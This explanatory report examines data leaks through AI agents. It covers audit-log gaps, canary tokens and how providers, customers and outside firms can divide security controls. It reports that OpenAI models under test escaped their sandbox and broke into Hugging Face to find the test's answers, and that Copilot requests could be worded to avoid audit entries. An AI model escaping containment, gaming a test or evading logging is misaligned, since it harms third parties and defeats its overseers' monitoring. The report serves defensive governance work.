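Customers also need to save the records themselves. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, a guide to copying the records into a customer's database, says that several of the logs go back only 30 days. Radware announced ShadowLeak about six weeks after the flaw was fixed. With a 30-day limit, a customer that began looking that day would have found no records from before the fix unless it had already been exporting them.

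Some omissions are documented, such as individual requests through OpenAI's tunnel. OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* states that older meetings that customers import into ChatGPT are also missing from the records for recordings. Customers can plan for that gap by keeping copies of the originals.

### The missing Copilot entries

An undocumented gap in an audit log is worse than a documented one, because an investigator may take a missing entry as proof that nothing happened. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that Copilot had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that a user could also cause this deliberately through the wording of a request. Someone about to join a competitor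 could have used Copilot to read files without creating the usual log entries.

Korman found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, and concluded that the gap could occur by chance in any organisation that used Copilot. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

Korman reported the gap on 4 July to Microsoft, which told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not list it in the public vulnerability register, because customers did not have to install anything. On 14 August it told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the problem more narrowly than Korman's headline does, as missing details in the audit events for files stored in SharePoint Online.

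The fix did not help anyone investigating earlier activity. Pistachio warned that records from before 18 August 2025 might be incomplete, so Copilot could have accessed a file even if an older log does not list it.

A customer can test for such gaps by asking the agent to open a canary file and then looking for the entry. The customer should word the request several different ways, because the 2025 fault did not affect every request. The customer should also repeat the test after updates and note how long each entry takes to appear.

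### Canaries in daily use

A canary can reveal a theft that no activity record shows, because the alert comes from the place where the thief uses the stolen data. The alert can also come quickly. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes decoy web servers that offered fake credentials for Amazon's cloud. In late August and early September 2026, someone took 53 of these credentials over six days. In one case, the thief tried to use 17 sets of credentials within ten seconds of taking them. The servers had no connection to an AI agent, but the same kind of credential also works as a canary in a mailbox or a prompt.

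The industrial security company Dragos used canaries to look for leaks among companies that run AI models for others. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos planted canaries in two million prompts and found three breaches, stolen prompts, and companies that ignored customers' instructions not to retain data. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon accounts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the bait also included host names and passwords that existed nowhere else.

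The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about 200 Amazon keys. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours and used them to search for more credentials. The companies were processing real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thought the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

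Some customers had asked for zero data retention, under which a company does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. In two of the breaches, the attackers still took some requests covered by this setting, which cannot stop an attacker who is already inside from copying a request as it arrives.

Dragos also found leaks that did not involve a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account by the anoni.net community, describes a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles each request and can read it in a log. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models.

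In all these cases, the data leaked after it had reached a company that was supposed to process it. The thieves did not need to mislead an agent, and an allowlist on the agent's browser would not have stopped them. The study therefore concerns a different risk from ShadowLeak and provides no evidence about how well outbound filters resist prompt injection.

### What a canary can attribute

Each canary in the study was unique, so Dragos could trace its use to a single prompt, and from there to the service that received it, the time and the privacy settings. When an attacker took everything sent to one company during a short period, the pattern of canary use also pointed to that company.

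A leak is harder to trace when a request passes through several companies. OpenRouter, for example, forwards customers' requests to many companies that run models, and some of those may forward them again. Every company on the route can read the full prompt, so the canary alone does not show which one leaked it.

A canary also cannot show whether a leak was deliberate. 林 (2026), in *測試逾 200 萬個提示詞 資安業者揭 3 家 AI 推理商遭駭洩漏金鑰*, quotes Dragos's researchers as saying that the bait gives the same result whether an intruder copied a company's logs or the company sold them. Telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as the company's own investigation.

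Programs that aren't stealing data can trigger some canaries. A security scanner can open a planted link, for example, so an attempt to log in with a planted key is much stronger evidence of theft. On 24 November the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests with zero data retention, and had automatically opened some of those addresses. MiniMax turned this feature off on the routes it had identified, and found no sign in the requests it checked that anything except the addresses had reached outsiders.

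OpenRouter reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three companies and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (access points for particular models), in some cases only as a precaution. Its investigation found no breach of OpenRouter itself. The page links to public notices from Novita, Phala and Together, but *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three companies it removed. Dragos did not name the three breached companies either, so they may not be the same three.

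OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continuously. A customer with fewer canaries should also spread them out over time, because in the largest breach, canaries sent outside the attackers' short collection periods would have revealed nothing.

A canary, such as a decoy key hidden in a document, raises an alert only if the thief uses it, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence that nothing was stolen. Someone who steals a contract to learn its price has no reason to try a key hidden in it. A customer could also include a unique link that raises an alert when opened, though a careful thief won't open it.

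A canary meant to detect theft through an agent is most informative when few others can reach it. If a canary key in a shared mailbox triggers an alert, the thief could be a colleague, someone with a stolen password or an attacker who misled the agent. If the key is in a folder that only the agent's account can open, the possible sources are the agent, the services that handle its data and anyone with administrator access. Activity records can then show whether the agent opened the folder shortly before the alert. If it did, the customer can cut off the agent's connectors and ask the provider for its records of outgoing requests from that period.

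## Who should operate the controls

When a canary alert points to an agent, the customer usually has to ask the provider where the agent's requests went. The customer also depends on the provider before an incident, since the provider enforces most limits on server-side tools. Some of this tracing and enforcement could go to the customer, to the operator of a connected service such as a mailbox or ticket system, or to an independent security firm.

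| | Provider | Customer | Connected service | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Every request from its own servers | Traffic on its own network, and any logs it receives | Requests to its own service | Whatever a client shows it |
| What it can block | Any server-side request | Connectors, and requests that cross its network | Reading, sharing and sending within its service | Nothing, unless a client routes traffic through its product |
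| Does it know which data is private? | Only if the customer specifies it | Better than anyone else, though its labels may be incomplete | It knows who may open each item | Only if the client specifies it |
| How fast it can act | Before the request leaves | Before the request leaves, if it crosses the customer's network; otherwise after a log arrives | As the agent reads or writes | At once with a filter; in days or weeks with a test |
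| What it gains from laxity | More finished tasks and fewer complaints | Faster work and lower costs | More use of its connector | Repeat business from a provider that likes its report |
| What it loses in a leak | Reputation and some contracts | Its secrets, its own customers' trust, and possibly fines | Reputation | Reputation |

The provider can stop a server-side request but may not know that a sentence in it comes from a contract the customer keeps secret, and the customer cannot see the request.

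A connected service has the best control over what happens inside it. A ticket system, for example, could use its visibility settings to stop an agent from posting comments that outsiders can read. A mailbox service could limit how many messages an agent reads in an hour, which would reduce what a thief could take. But neither service can track where the text goes after the agent has read it.

A security firm can test the boundary or sell a filter that the traffic passes through. Outside researchers are clearly useful as testers, since they found ShadowLeak, EchoLeak and the gap in Copilot's audit log. But a firm that sells protection benefits from alarming findings, and one paid by a provider may benefit from lenient ones. A firm whose filter reads the traffic also becomes one more company that could leak it.

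### The case for the provider

A provider can check every request from its browser, code runner and connectors while the full address and content are still readable. One change on its servers protects every customer, including small companies that have never opened the administration settings. Some controls, such as OpenAI's exact-address check, are practical only at a provider's scale. A provider could also notice that agents working for several companies have begun contacting the same unfamiliar site, a pattern no single customer could see.

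Customers have to trust the provider for most of this. They can run leak tests, but they cannot inspect the filter or the provider's alerts. Providers also decide how much to tell customers. Microsoft, for example, chose not to announce the gap in Copilot's audit log. Repairs can take weeks, as they did for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent.

Providers also profit from open access. An agent that can reach any site finishes more tasks, and users notice a blocked page immediately but may never notice a leak. As a hypothetical example, suppose a leak costs a customer $1 million, customers trace one leak in ten to the provider, and each traced leak costs the provider $200,000 in compensation and lost business. Each leak then costs the provider $20,000 on average, so it would lose money by spending $100,000 to prevent one, even though its customers would save close to $1 million.

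Competition reduces this conflict of interest, because large companies ask about security before they buy. Providers have also built restrictions that make their products less convenient, such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. But Lockdown Mode is optional, and OpenAI's hosted sandboxes allow outbound access by default.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gives unusually detailed evidence of how well a provider notices what its own agents send out. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

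The incident happened in OpenAI's research systems, and the company reports no effect on its customers' data. No outsider had planted instructions, so it was not prompt injection. It is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT's filters, but good evidence about whether a provider acts on warning signs in its own records.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the models obtained credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models copied some private test data into a public dataset. The dates below come from OpenAI's accounts and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

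| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline; tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face's production systems |
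| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly confirms its role |

Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's ability to monitor its agents was in doubt if it had been unaware of their activity. OpenAI's later reports describe a different failure, in which some staff had seen warning signs since May but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the signs were. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but staff let the test continue.

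Activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. A company has the strongest reason to watch for harm to itself. Customers should therefore ask whether a provider's monitoring also raises alerts about data sent to outside sites.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. When OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, they alerted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and by comparing it they made the connection within a day of OpenAI's alert.

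In *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Cloud Security Alliance), Borah (2026) argues that what was missing was a way to stop the agents partway, not detection. The decision on 27 June supports this. But OpenAI describes no response to the renewed activity between 8 and 19 July, so detection failed too.

OpenAI stopped the test and at first blocked all outbound access from the affected type of research system. Its longer-term changes include:

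- more isolated sandboxes for code that models write;
- network controls designed so that one compromised component cannot open a route to the internet;
- automated attacks on these boundaries to test them continuously;
- compulsory monitoring of models' written reasoning during all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol;
- clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it.

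For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI already had monitoring of written reasoning in July but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved the monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch something unfamiliar.

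Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which also set the limits of the outside review. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days in total at OpenAI for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes them as saying they took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

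However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June decision to let the test continue and the alert that finally led to a response. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access to models and training data.

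Hugging Face bore much of the cost, although it had not chosen to use the agents. It had to rebuild systems, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences.

### The case for the customer

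The customer knows which data would do the most damage if it leaked, and usually suffers much of the loss. It can apply one policy to agents from several providers. If it runs the agents' tools in its own network, it can block a site without waiting for a provider and keep its own record of every request those tools make.

Controls that a customer does not operate can also fail the customer during an incident. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before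 an incident.

The intrusion at Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Many customers, such as a business with one part-time administrator, could not do the same.

Customers also benefit from loose controls. A manager whose agent keeps failing may press the administrator to widen the allowlist, and a leak may harm patients or job applicants who had no part in that decision. A customer's incentives are therefore better than a provider's but still imperfect.

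### Cloud contracts and data protection law

Cloud contracts usually divide security between the cloud company and the customer, an arrangement known as shared responsibility. The cloud company secures its buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer secures its own accounts, data and settings. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare server normally configures the server's firewall itself, whereas one that rents a finished email application mostly manages users and sharing.

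An agent with server-side tools resembles a finished application, so the provider is responsible for enforcement and the customer for choosing the data and connectors. They share responsibility for an allowlist, because the customer writes it and the provider enforces it. If the contract makes the customer responsible for "configuration", the customer could take the blame for a rule that the provider failed to apply. The contract should therefore state who must show that the filter works, and what records the provider will supply after a leak.

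The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes some duties that a contract cannot remove. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that uses a workplace agent is normally the controller, and the agent's provider is normally a processor.

Under Article 28, the controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. The contract must require the processor to follow documented instructions and to allow audits, including inspections. Article 32 requires both companies to take security measures that suit the risk. It does not mention allowlists or DLP, so a customer cannot assume the law requires its provider to offer them.

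The GDPR also requires a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach to tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must normally tell the people affected as well. Anyone harmed can claim compensation from either company if that company is legally responsible, and a company that pays in full can recover the other's share.

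These duties cover only personal data, so the theft of a price list or source code may trigger none of them. A provider that knows of a flaw but of no actual leak may not have to tell customers under these rules, because a flaw is not itself a breach. A leak that appears in nobody's records will probably never be reported to a regulator either.

### Standards and government guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Its control AC-4 requires an organisation to enforce its own rules about where information may travel within a system and between connected systems. When data passes between systems with different policies, the information's owners give guidance at the points where software enforces the rules. A transfer between organisations may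 also need an agreement on how to enforce them. AC-4 fits an arrangement in which the customer sets the policy and the provider enforces it, though NIST did not write the control for agents.

The current text of SC-7, the control on system boundaries, requires organisations to monitor and control communications at a system's external connections and at key internal ones. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, reproduces this text in *System and Communications Protection*. An addition to SC-7 requires organisations to refuse all inbound and outbound traffic except what they have approved, according to the older wording in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*. NIST includes this rule in its standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems. Another addition, on preventing exfiltration, is in none of the standard sets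 that NIST Mapper shows, so organisations have to choose to add it.

NIST's catalogue also has a control for external services, titled "Consistent Interests of Consumers and Providers", which covers the possibility that an outside supplier's interests may differ from the customer's. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-7* reproduces the guidance on SC-7, which warns that shared telecommunications services may increase risk "despite contract security provisions". The same caution makes sense for server-side tools that many customers share.

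NIST plans versions of the catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents. It renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* in October 2026, but still lists both versions as proposals. Until NIST publishes them, organisations have to interpret the general controls themselves.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced more specific joint guidance with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends human approval for network egress, data loss prevention tuned to agents' behaviour, and regular third-party reviews. It warns that tools may act outside the area an organisation monitors, as a server-side browser does.

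The guidance tells organisations to assign responsibility for errors and harm, but it does not specify who should do what. Its advice on deploying and operating agents, including human approval, is for vendors and operators jointly. A customer and its provider could both follow the guidance and each assume that the other was checking outbound requests.

The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many mailbox assistants. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice that mentions live monitoring, logs of agents' actions and a way to halt agents.

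### The case for dividing control

The provider could enforce the rules, since requests leave from its servers, and the customer could set them, since it knows which data matters. An outside firm could test whether the rules work, because it didn't build the filter and doesn't have to defend it.

NIST's catalogue supports the separation. AC-5 advises that the people who run access controls should not also run the audit. Another control calls for an independent party to verify a developer's security testing, and requires that this party have enough information or the authority to obtain it. METR's work at OpenAI met only part of that standard, because OpenAI chose which week the reviewers would examine.

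The most serious objection is that nobody may feel responsible for the result. OpenAI lost track of warnings between its own teams, and this could happen more easily between three companies. A written list of tasks helps only if it names one party for each task and sets a deadline for passing on an alert. The customer and provider can rehearse handling an alert by planting a canary and timing how long the provider takes to report where it went.

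Divided control also does little for customers who never write a policy. They need a strict default, with outbound access closed or limited until someone opens it. This will block some useful work, and customers will complain. But they can see when a task is blocked and change the setting, whereas they may never learn about a leak.

Connectors also change too often for a yearly outside review to keep up, so the customer still has to repeat its own leak tests. Customers could reduce the cost by sharing one review of the provider's filter and separately testing only their own settings. They should choose the shared review's scope together, or let the tester choose it, so the provider cannot exclude the weakest part.

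Dividing the roles among different parties does not create a second barrier, because if the provider's filter fails, neither the customer's policy nor an earlier test will stop a request that carries stolen data. Borah therefore advises against relying on one provider's safeguards and recommends adding specialist security suppliers. For server-side tools, however, another supplier's filter helps only if the provider routes traffic through it. A customer with very sensitive data gets a more dependable second barrier by keeping that data away from agents with server-side web access, or by moving the tools into its own network.

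Dividing control between the provider and the customer is still the best choice for most customers. They can't check the result if the provider has sole control, while sole customer control leaves small companies unprotected and doesn't cover server-side requests. Large companies with the staff to run their own tools should take over enforcement where a leak would do the most damage, and divide control elsewhere.

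| Task | Who should do it | Where the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Set the default limits | The provider, with outbound access closed or narrowly limited | NVIDIA's red team recommends narrow allowlists, but OpenAI's hosted sandboxes start open |
| Choose the data and connectors an agent may use | The customer | The six agencies advise against sensitive tasks, but providers sell agents for company mail and files |
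| Enforce rules on server-side tools | The provider, following the customer's policy | Borah considers one provider's safeguards inadequate |
| Enforce rules on tools in the customer's network | The customer | Anthropic leaves this to the customer, but small companies may lack the staff |
| Limit sharing and sending inside a connected service | The service's operator, using the customer's settings | Operators add write actions that customers may not have reviewed |
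| Approve unusual requests | A person the customer names | The six agencies recommend human approval, but Meta warns that users may confirm without thinking |
| Record outgoing requests | The provider, with a copy for the customer | Investigators need detail, but employees may not want their searches on record |
| Stop a suspicious agent | Whichever of the provider and customer notices first | Stopping early limits the harm, but on 27 June OpenAI's staff judged it unnecessary |
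| Test the boundary | An independent firm, with the customer's own tests after each change | METR wants broad access, but OpenAI limited its review to one week of events |
| Repair flaws and tell customers about them | The provider, even if customers have nothing to install | Microsoft chose not to announce the gap in Copilot's audit log, so Pistachio did |
| Notify regulators and victims | The customer, for personal data, using facts from the provider | The GDPR gives the customer 72 hours but sets the provider no fixed number, so contracts have to settle it |
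| Pay for the damage | The party whose failure caused it | Customers want compensation for the whole loss, while providers have reason to cap it |
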